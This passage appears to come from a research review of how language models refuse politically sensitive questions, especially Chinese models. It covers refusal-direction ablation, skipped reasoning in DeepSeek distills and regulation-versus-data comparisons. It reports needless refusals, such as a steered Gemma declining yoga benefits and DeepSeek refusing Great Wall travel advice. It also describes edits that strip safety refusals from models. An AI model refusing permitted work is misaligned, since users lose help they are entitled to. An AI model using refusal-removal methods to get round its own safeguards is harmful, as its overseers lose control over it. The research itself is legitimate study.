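The average declined request has a projection of 2.5 and the average answered one −2.5. The new request is therefore on the declined side, about halfway between neutral and a typical refusal. A request with activations $(5, 1)$ would score −0.1, almost neutral, even though it is far from $o$, because the projection ignores any difference at right angles to $\hat r$.

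The direction may also just separate topics, such as history from recipes if every request in $D$ is about June 1989 and every request in $A$ is about cooking. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for 48 prompts, and it perfectly separated the politically sensitive half from the rest. The same method worked equally well on food and technology, and even on randomly assigned labels, because with thousands of numbers per prompt a classifier can separate almost any two small groups.

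A better test is to train classifiers on five sensitive topics and see whether they recognise the sixth. They did, with an average accuracy of 94% to 100%, depending on the model. The models therefore represent political sensitivity in general. But so does Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that refused none of Frank's English political prompts. Finding that a model recognises a sensitive subject doesn't show that the model is restricted from discussing it.

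### From one direction to several

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 downloadable chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and computed a direction for each from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refusals fell sharply when the researchers erased the direction from the activations. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

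The yoga reply shows that a model's stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one, since the researchers' intervention caused this refusal. The experiment also doesn't establish what the direction represents. The researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than declined requests with answered ones, and the models declined nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The direction could therefore represent harm, refusal, or both.

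According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the user's instruction and the second in the tokens that follow. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a manipulated prompt has stopped it from refusing. According to the same review, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal.

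Refusals made for different reasons also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. They compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a Gemma model, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

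Adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Without the safety direction, the models refused few harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanising ones. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to a refusal that disappears when a direction is removed than to one that appears when a direction is added, because adding many different directions can produce refusals that the model wouldn't normally give. The 11 kinds of refusal studied did not include political censorship.

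*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals due to danger share a main direction, while features specific to each type emerge sharply in the last layers.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the individual parts of a network that produce a refusal by examining *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another. One of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, in a middle layer, focused on the politically sensitive word and helped trigger a refusal signal that later heads strengthened. Human labelers judged that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests before any intervention, 32 after Frank disabled its triggering head, and 8 after an intervention on ten heads in several layers. A part can thus contribute to a refusal even if disabling it alone changes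 almost nothing.

### Skipped reasoning in DeepSeek's distilled models

Cyberey and Evans began with eight chat models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI. They estimated how likely each model was to refuse each of about 1,000 harmful and harmless prompts. They then computed a refusal direction inside each model from averages that gave more weight to clearer refusals and clearer answers. Weakening this direction in Llama-3.1-8B cut its average refusal probability on one set of harmful requests from 0.92 to 0.11. Strengthening it raised the refusal probability on everyday instructions from 0.01 to 0.93. The researchers treat refusals of harmful requests as a form of censorship, but these tests did not cover refusals about Chinese politics.

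For political censorship they turned to three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and gave them 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The models often skipped their written reasoning, as R1 had in its censored replies. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Type of request | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
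| Harmless | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Politically sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |

The model skipped its reasoning in about 97% of its political refusals ($31.5/32.4$), compared with 19% of its refusals of harmful requests ($4.3/23.0$). For another 44% of the political prompts, it skipped its reasoning but did not refuse, and many of these replies followed the government's position.

These rates are far higher than the 0.15% to 0.30% that Naseh and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's distilled models. The two studies used different questions and may also have used different settings. DeepSeek recommends a setting that makes the model start reasoning, but Cyberey and Evans left it off to see whether the model would skip reasoning.

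They then looked for a direction that controls whether the model skips its reasoning. The first token after the reasoning section opens shows whether the model will reason, so they scored each prompt by the probability of skipping minus the probability of reasoning at that token. They used these scores to weight the averages, as they had done for refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning more often when they strengthened the direction and less often when they weakened it. With the direction weakened, the model also explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including the role of government censorship.

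The replies about Taiwan are harder to interpret. Without intervention, the model skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. It reasoned and called the matter complex when the direction was somewhat weakened, and described Taiwan as an independent nation when the direction was weakened much further. The experiment gives no reason to treat any of the three replies as the model's own view. Whether Taiwan is a country is partly a political judgement, so a different answer isn't evidence of hidden knowledge the way a correct date would be.

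Skipped reasoning may also be more a sign of censorship than its cause. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, studied a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and ordinary answers, 96% of the refusals came without reasoning, but only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and long ones that repeated the official line. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three. Skipping raised the probability that the first word would be an apology, but rarely by enough to cause a refusal. The effect might be larger on political questions, which this experiment left out.

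### Do political and safety refusals share a mechanism?

García-Ferrero and colleagues weakened a direction in Qwen3-Next-80B, and the model stopped refusing requests on politically sensitive topics but still refused harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Political and safety refusals therefore don't use exactly the same mechanism. The skipped reasoning in DeepSeek's distilled models also suggests that the two kinds of refusal came from different training.

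Frank's first study compared the political and safety directions. The political direction was the difference between average activations on politically sensitive prompts and on matched ordinary ones, and the safety direction was the same difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, a distilled DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer tested, with cosines mostly below 0.07. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a cosine of 0.93 in an early layer, but this fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. Small samples can give very misleading results. Yi's cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs.

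The low cosines show that these models represent political sensitivity and harmfulness differently, but not that the refusals are separate, because both directions come from the content of the prompts, whatever the model replied. The two representations could still trigger the same refusal mechanism. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also removed political censorship, which would point to a shared later step. The labelled replies only partly support this report, since 35% were still refusals and 23% were evasions, though they include replies from tests with weak interventions.

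Frank also notes that García-Ferrero and colleagues found political refusals in Qwen3 resistant to the standard edit for safety refusals. A separate political mechanism could explain this, but so could the way they measure refusals. They count answers that follow the government's line as refusals, so an edit that removed every apology but left those answers unchanged would look like a failure.

On this evidence, the models probably recognise political and dangerous content separately but use some of the same machinery to refuse both, and the amount of overlap seems to vary between models.

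### Refusals after retraining or editing

The AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. A fixed set can miss topics that nobody thought to include, so Rager and colleagues built a program that discovers refused topics. It gets a model to list sensitive terms, removes duplicates, and uses the terms it finds to prompt further lists. It then has the model write six requests about each term and tries to get them answered. A term counts as refused if the model fails to write or answer at least half of them.

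The researchers first tried the program on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had published its safety training data. The program found 83% of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse, compared with 77% when the researchers asked the model for a list. The program's advantage was much greater on the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, where it found refusals on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system that direct questions had missed. DeepSeek had trained this model from Meta's Llama 3.3, which answered requests on the same subjects, so the restriction must have come from DeepSeek's training.

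A version of R1 1776 of the same size refused none of the China-related topic groups when each weight was stored in 16 bits, but refused ten when compressed to 8 bits per weight. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version skipped its reasoning and gave the old stock apology. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API had been running a compressed version, while its tests had used the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025.

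Compression adds no political training, so the weights of R1 1776 must still have held much of what produced the original refusals. The retraining probably made those refusals less likely without erasing their source. An evaluator checking whether a restriction is gone should test both the exact copy people use and compressed copies.

In figures from October 2026, Interpretic AI reported a more complete change. By the company's own count, editing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reduced its censored answers from 98 of 113 to 4. The other 109 answers were counted as uncensored, but they could still be wrong.

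After Frank removed Qwen3-8B's political direction, the model almost never refused, but it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Of 96 replies across several strengths of intervention, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this direction carries factual knowledge about the events as well as the signal to censor them. Very strong interventions can also damage a model in general, and 19% of the replies were incoherent. Either way, false answers after an edit are poor evidence that the model never knew the facts.

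Frank reports that three other models answered accurately after their political directions were removed, but the labelled replies show a much smaller change. Of 32 replies, 15 were accurate before the edit and 17 after, while evasions fell from six to four. The models already answered most of the questions, so the edit had little to improve.

### What a successful edit shows

When a small edit removes a behaviour and leaves everything else unchanged, the behaviour was to some extent separable from the rest of the model. We would expect this of a narrow content constraint added late in training. However, it doesn't follow that any behaviour that is easy to edit was imposed, or that a real value would resist editing.

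But values may be just as easy to edit as restrictions. Cyberey and Evans adapted their method from earlier work by Cyberey and others, which used it to strengthen or weaken gender bias in language models. Such a bias can affect replies on all kinds of subjects, and it usually doesn't come from a content rule. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning also changed models' stances on immigration within the first tenth of training.

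Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a behaviour comes from a narrow restriction or from a broad value. If this kind of edit would succeed on 90% of restrictions and 75% of values, a success raises the probability of a restriction only to

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 55\%.$$

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A researcher could estimate them by training some models on a narrow rule and others on a broad value, then making the same edits to both.

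An edit can also introduce new behavior. The shift from calling Taiwan's status complex to calling Taiwan an independent nation may have come from pushing the activations into a range the model rarely reaches in normal use. Retraining can add a slant more directly, through the example answers the new developer chooses. The edited Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues tested had been lightly fine-tuned to repair damage from the edit. Other fine-tuning in the same study was enough by itself to make Qwen more truthful, so an improvement in the edited models could come from the edit, the repair or both.

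Control edits help rule out some of these possibilities. Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, as well as random ones, and no single test changed the rate of political refusals by more than 8.3 percentage points. General disturbance therefore can't explain why the refusals disappeared when Frank removed the political direction. To detect a new slant, an evaluator would also need to compare the original and edited models on subjects the edit wasn't meant to affect. Lin similarly recommends checking for lost abilities and shifts in values after any fine-tuning.

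Removing refusals also won't change answers that follow the Party's line if the two have different causes. In Frank's second study, Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political prompts, 8 of them about Tiananmen. An edit that removed every refusal and had no other effect would have changed 7.5% of the replies. Newer models may refuse even less often. On 16 political prompts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused one and Qwen3-8B four, while two Qwen3.5 models gave no outright refusals. Over the same releases, the average score for following the Party's line rose from 4.33 to 5.00 on a five-point scale.

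An AI model assigned those scores, and in a related task a human reviewer agreed with it on only 14 of the 43 replies it labelled evasive. The exact scores are therefore doubtful, but human reviewers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest of these models. They classed 94% of its replies to 32 Chinese prompts as propaganda and none as refusals. For a model like this, the set $D$ of declined requests is empty and the refusal direction is undefined. García-Ferrero and colleagues avoid this problem by putting official-line answers in $D$, but their direction then mixes declining to answer with answering in the government's terms.

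Even if an edit restores accurate answers and changes nothing else, it doesn't explain why the model had the restriction. Rager and colleagues point out that a refusal may come from deliberate training or from a model generalising in ways its developer didn't intend. They write that distinguishing the two requires access to the training data.

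## Separating regulation from training data and market demand

A restriction in a model's weights may still come from regulation, training data, market demand or the model's limited ability. To isolate one of these causes, a researcher would have to change it and keep the others fixed:

| Possible origin | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | One developer trains the same model twice, once under the rules and once exempt from them |
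| Training data | One model, with the same post-training, learns from two collections that differ only in the text of interest |
| Market demand | One developer, under the same rules, builds versions for customers with different preferences |
| Limited ability | One model answers sensitive and harmless questions that are equally difficult |

Outsiders can run the training-data experiment on a small scale, but to study regulation and market demand they have to use whatever models companies release. A Chinese model may differ from an American one in all four respects.

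### Refusals in models made under the rules

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions about people, events, laws and organisations in Chinese politics. Some were about events censored on Chinese social media, and others came from Human Rights Watch reports or from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, but got fewer conversations from Baidu's Ernie Bot.

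| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 9% |
| Three GPT and two Llama models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT only) |

To count refusals, the researchers searched short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable". This method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. However, the list included "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance could count as a refusal. The researchers also sent the questions through APIs, so a service filter like the one Qiu and colleagues encountered at DeepSeek may have caused some of the refusals.

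The inaccurate answers probably have more than one cause. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The Chinese government does not describe Liu this way, so the model had probably learned too little about him and guessed. Another reply, that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist and that everyone should obey the law, sounds much more like a trained response.

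Pan and Xu also found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers, even after they excluded refusals. This is weaker evidence, because much of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. In their supplement, ChatGLM averages 447 characters and DeepSeek about 400 without refusals, more than GPT-4 or either Llama model.

All four Chinese models refused more often than any of the five American ones. If country made no difference and the models were independent, the Chinese models would have the four highest rates in only one of $\binom{9}{4} = 126$ equally likely arrangements. But the American models all derive from the work of two companies, OpenAI and Meta. Counting six developers instead of nine models raises the chance to one in $\binom{6}{4} = 15$, or about 7%. Asking each model thousands of questions makes the estimate of its refusal rate more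 precise but doesn't add developers to the comparison.

The choice of models can even determine the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models on requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating an election, and on non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the two countries' models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. However, 17 of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large ($p = 0.243$). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who mostly asked for facts, but a comparison between countries can establish little with so few developers.

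### Chinese and English prompts

Pan and Xu made three further comparisons to test other explanations for the gap. If slanted or censored Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu had no English results for Ernie Bot. They conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap.

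Comparing a model's refusal rates in Chinese and English is a weaker test of whether training data caused the refusals than it seems, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. A Chinese developer may also filter its English training text. Either would make the two rates more alike, even if the data had caused the refusals.

Counting only refusals can also understate a language difference. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues on lawful political activity, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for instance by pointing users to official channels, but only 2% in English. Pan and Xu's list of phrases would miss many such replies. If the models they tested behaved similarly, the difference between languages was larger than they measured.

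Prompt language is generally poor evidence of a refusal's origin. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared refusals to questions about political figures. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, although their American developers don't train them under Chinese rules. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, as did Mistral, a French model. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, which domestic politics could explain, but YandexGPT's rate was also high in Spanish. Some replies counted as refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person. A model may also refuse more in a language because it was trained on less text in that language.

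### Sensitive and less sensitive topics

Pan and Xu also marked 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive, including ones about Deng Xiaoping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions than on the full set. If the Chinese models were weaker or more cautious in general, the gap should have been large on these questions too. The published comparison understates the contrast between sensitive and less sensitive topics, because the full set includes the 30 less sensitive questions.

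This is good evidence against general weakness or caution as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against training data as the cause, because of how the researchers chose the 30 questions. They first used their own judgement, then searched for each topic on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to check that information was available. The less sensitive topics therefore also had plenty of accessible Chinese text. A model that had learned only from the censored Chinese internet, with no refusal tuning, might also do better on them.

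The choice also depended on wording. Pan and Xu classed the Great Leap Forward as sensitive but the famine that followed it as less sensitive. When they asked about the famine in Chinese, they called it the "three years of difficulty", a phrase Chinese officials use.

Newer models show an even sharper contrast between topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help spread claims in information operations (organised attempts to influence public opinion). DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of those critical of China. General political caution could explain Claude's refusals, but it wouldn't explain DeepSeek's 78-point drop. The test measures willingness to write a claim, so these figures aren't comparable with Pan and Xu's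 refusal rates.

Market demand is harder to exclude, because customers may care about particular topics too. A Chinese bank might want a chatbot that discusses Deng Xiaoping but not Tiananmen, even if no law required it. Refusals that help neither the customer nor the regulator are more informative. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks near the site carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Few customers would want that refusal, and the rules don't require it. A developer that worries more about being penalized for a forbidden answer than about refusing needlessly could easily produce it by accident.

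### Before and after the Measures

The third comparison is between models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before that date and refused 10% of the questions. The three Chinese models released later refused 43% on average, while American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. We would expect this pattern if the Measures had increased refusals.

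However, ChatGLM is the only Chinese model from before the Measures, so its low rate could come from the timing or from something particular to ChatGLM. Pan and Xu mention its academic origins as one possibility. The later models range from 32% to 60% under the same rules. That 28-point spread is larger than the 22 points between ChatGLM and the lowest of them, so differences between developers could explain ChatGLM's low rate. Chinese companies also had to censor online content long before the Measures, so ChatGLM's developers weren't free of regulation.

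Following one developer through several releases and asking each version the same questions would be more convincing. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 provides another date to test. If the standard drives the models' behaviour, versions released after that date should refuse less and repeat the official line more often. Market pressure could also reduce refusals, but foreign customers would have little reason to want more of the official line.

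Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulation and censorship. They argue that the alternative explanations can't fully explain the gap, and that regulation may be an important factor. Their data support that conclusion but don't show how many of DeepSeek's 36 points came from regulation.

### State media in models that China doesn't regulate

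Waight and colleagues examined training data directly in six studies, most of them on models from American companies. They began with two sets of text that the Chinese state had coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In their first study, they searched an open Chinese training collection and matched 1.64% of its documents to these articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news website, so excluding official sites would still leave most of this text in the collection.

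Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. It used 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated text, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for about 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included the state's wording, although it could have come from websites that copied or quoted it.

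The third study came closest to the ideal experiment on training data. The researchers took Meta's Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese text, and gave copies of it further pre-training on one of three collections:

- news articles that followed government scripts,
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or
- ordinary Chinese web pages.

They then gave every copy the same English post-training and compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of a Llama 2 model that had only the post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The other two collections had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on ordinary web pages agreed, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

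Only the additional text differed, so this is strong evidence that state-scripted news can cause a slant. The effect was largest in Chinese and also strong in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, but English answers shifted too. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles near the end of its training, and recent text tends to have more influence than earlier text. Another limitation is that GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable, although the researchers compared AI and human judgements in a related study and found little bias.

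The fourth study looked for the same slant in commercial models. Human judges had found GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable when the question was in Chinese, and AI judges found the same for other models. The difference grew with model size. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the results were similar.

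Chinese writers may speak well of China for reasons unrelated to state media. The sixth study partly addresses this objection by looking at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in its own language rather than in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, two of the models showed no such difference. National pride alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, but the result is still a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the rest in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on all six together.

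### Where the two studies meet

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o appear in both studies. In Chinese, they refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions, yet AI judges rated their answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. State media can therefore slant a model's answers without making it refuse. The low refusal rates also show that training on Chinese web text isn't enough to produce refusal rates of 30% or 60%. However, Chinese developers may use far more Chinese text and may filter it first, so training data could still contribute to their models' refusals.

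The studies also measure different things. Pan and Xu counted refusals and answers that missed the basic facts, in models whose developers had to follow Chinese rules. Waight and colleagues asked which of two answers was more favourable, mostly in models outside Chinese regulation. An answer can state every fact correctly and still flatter the government, so neither measure can replace the other.

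Waight and colleagues also compared answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. Both models answered in Chinese, so the language of the prompt can't explain the difference. It could come from R1's training text, its post-training or both.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that American models also treat China differently when asked for practical help. The models refused 22.9% of requests for help with lawful political activity in China, but none of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Chinese rules can't have required these refusals. The models may have learned from their training data that political organising in China is dangerous, or their safety training may have led them to refuse requests that only look risky. For Chinese models, the gap was 62.1 percentage points. If the same causes accounted for 22.9 points of that gap,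 the remaining 39 or so would reflect everything that sets Chinese models apart, including regulation, data and developers' choices.

Chinese models often refused to help with criticism of the government that involved no organising. Liu, Yu and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the models couldn't tell it apart from criticism that did. They asked four of the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three always cooperated, and these correctly recognised 95.2% of the criticism without organising as non-mobilising. The refusals could still come from precautions against uncertain rules, overly broad safety training or slanted data, which the researchers say their experiment cannot separate.

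### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version keeps the pre-training data fixed. If the base model describes the Tiananmen crackdown and the post-trained version won't, the change came from post-training. If the base model already repeats the official line, the pre-training text is the more likely source.

Post-training also changes how a model answers in general, so the evaluator needs a comparison with ordinary topics. Let $s$ be the refusal rate. The change specific to sensitive topics is

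$$\big(s_{\text{post}}^{\text{sensitive}} - s_{\text{base}}^{\text{sensitive}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{post}}^{\text{ordinary}} - s_{\text{base}}^{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

For example, if post-training raises refusals from 2% to 40% on sensitive topics and from 2% to 8% on ordinary ones, the increase specific to sensitive topics is $38 - 6 = 32$ percentage points.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on political questions. After post-training, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Meta's Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen. Because both American models also became more neutral, Qwen's increase alone is not evidence of Chinese regulation.

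A more direct test of Chinese political topics comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a copy of the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the internal activity of the post-trained version on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The copy learned the general effects of post-training this way, but had little opportunity to learn anything specific to rare topics. The researchers then measured how far the two models' activity differed on 518 groups of ten new prompts. They expressed each group's average difference $\bar s$ as

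$$z = \frac{\bar s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference on harmless prompts.

For Qwen, prompts on topics sensitive in China scored $z = 5.01$ on one measure of difference and 4.33 on another, where 1.645 marks roughly the top 5%. Closely related harmless prompts scored slightly below zero. A Llama 2 pair tested the same way showed no peak on these topics, so not every kind of post-training produces this peak. For an older DeepSeek model, the scores were only 0.85 and 1.76, which is weak evidence at best.

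The method detects a difference in internal activity without using the model's answers, so the Qwen result could reflect refusals, official-line answers or extra training to discuss these topics carefully. Haselhorst and colleagues also point out that such a comparison can't establish intent.

Ordinary political leanings seem to follow a different pattern. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models with public training data. They classified the stance of training documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared it with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting guides. The stances in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88. Most of the base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through post-training in OLMo 3, the one model with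 public post-training data.

The correlation is very uncertain because it covers only eight issues. If each issue counts as one data point, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The data were also mostly English, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese topics. But it shows that a base model can have consistent political stances before anyone trains it to answer users, so an evaluator should check the base model before attributing such stances to post-training.

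Base models are hard to test because they may continue a question with more questions or drift off the subject. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that chat models often lean further left than their base models, but notes that this could be partly an artefact of the base models' incoherent replies. Suppose both versions have a true lean of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 40% of the base model's answers are random, with an average of 0. The base model's measured lean is then $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and post-training appears to have added 0.2 when it only made the answers more coherent. An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing the probabilities that the base model gives to two prepared continuations, such as "In June 1989 the army opened fire" and "In June 1989 the army kept order", instead of relying on free answers.

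Even a perfect comparison of this kind identifies only the stage of training at which a behavior was introduced. A developer can add the same behavior in post-training to satisfy a regulator, a customer or its own staff, and the weights would look the same in each case.

### When regulation works through the data

Regulation can also affect pre-training, so it is misleading to treat "regulation" and "training data" as rival explanations. Under China's national standard, developers should reject whole sources that contain too much forbidden material. In a report on its 2025 campaign, cited by Pan and Xu, the regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. These changes came too late to explain the 2023 BaiChuan model's 60% refusal rate, but later models may contain less information about sensitive subjects because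 of them. An evaluator who found this gap in a later base model would be right to attribute it to the data but could still miss the regulator's role.

The state also shapes the data before any AI company collects it. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left few accounts of protests and other collective action on the Chinese internet. Waight and colleagues found that state-coordinated articles spread widely across other websites. A developer in any country who collects Chinese web pages gets data shaped by both, even if no regulator is involved in training the model.

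A model may therefore lack information because the developer filtered it out or because the web lacked it. Researchers can investigate by giving base models from several countries questions in Chinese about little-known events, such as the 2009 protests in the city of Shishou, which are among Pan and Xu's 145 topics. If foreign models trained on large amounts of Chinese web text answer as poorly as the Chinese ones, the web probably lacked the information. If only the Chinese models answer poorly, filtering becomes more likely, although the foreign models may have been trained on English pages about the protests. A developer's records of which sources it rejected, and why, would be much better evidence.

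## Testing whether a stance extends beyond the restricted topics

An evaluator can test where else a model's stance will appear by changing the circumstances around a question and checking whether the answer changes. These tests need only questions and answers, so they work on closed models as well as downloaded ones. They are useful even when the stance's origin is known, because knowing how a model acquired a stance doesn't tell a user where it will appear next.

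Each test compares what a narrow rule and a value disposition predict:

| What the evaluator changes | A narrow rule predicts | A value disposition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The stance may vanish with the sensitive name or phrase | The stance stays much the same |
| Country | The stance vanishes abroad and in an invented country | The stance persists |
| Language | The stance is strongest where the developer trained or tested most | The stance is similar in every language |
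| Stated operator | The stance may depend on whether the operator is in China | The stance is similar for every operator |
| Cost | The model sacrifices other goals only to protect the official position | The model makes similar sacrifices on unrelated subjects |
| Practical task | Only passages about the restricted topic change | Judgements change wherever the same principle matters |

The country test is usually the most informative, because it removes the legal reason for the stance and keeps the principle. The other tests are easier to misread. A model can learn a rule that depends on what a question means, so a stance that stays the same when the question is reworded could come from either an imposed constraint or a learned value. A value may also look weaker in a language the model handles badly.

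The cost test needs a quantity the evaluator can raise, such as the trade local shops would lose because of a lawful march. The mayor of an invented town asks whether to ban the march, and the evaluator increases the loss from $1,000 until the model recommends a ban. A model that generally puts order above protest should recommend a ban at a much smaller loss than a comparison model does. If the model only follows a rule about China, both models should recommend a ban at about the same loss.

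### A crackdown in Beijing, Gwangju and an invented capital

Suppose a model says that the Chinese government had to use force in June 1989 to keep the country stable. To test whether it would excuse other governments too, the evaluator can ask about a fairly close match, such as Gwangju, where South Korean troops killed pro-democracy protesters in May 1980. The evaluator can also move the event to an invented country. In every version, soldiers fire on unarmed protesters, the government says it acted to prevent chaos, and the model has to say whether the government was justified.

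The evaluator writes many such sets and counts the replies that excuse the government. These invented results show what three different models might do:

| Measure | Comparison model | Narrow rule about China | General deference to authority | Rule triggered by the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses the government, Beijing | 5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Excuses the government, Gwangju | 5% | 6% | 55% | 8% |
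| Excuses the government, invented country | 10% | 11% | 60% | 12% |
| Turns to China when asked about Gwangju | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The three models are indistinguishable on Beijing. On the other two events, the deferential model excuses the government 50 percentage points more often than the comparison model, while the model with the narrow rule does so only 1 point more often. The model in the last column seldom excuses the foreign governments, but it often drops the subject of Gwangju and recites China's official positions, which an evaluator who counted only excuses would miss.

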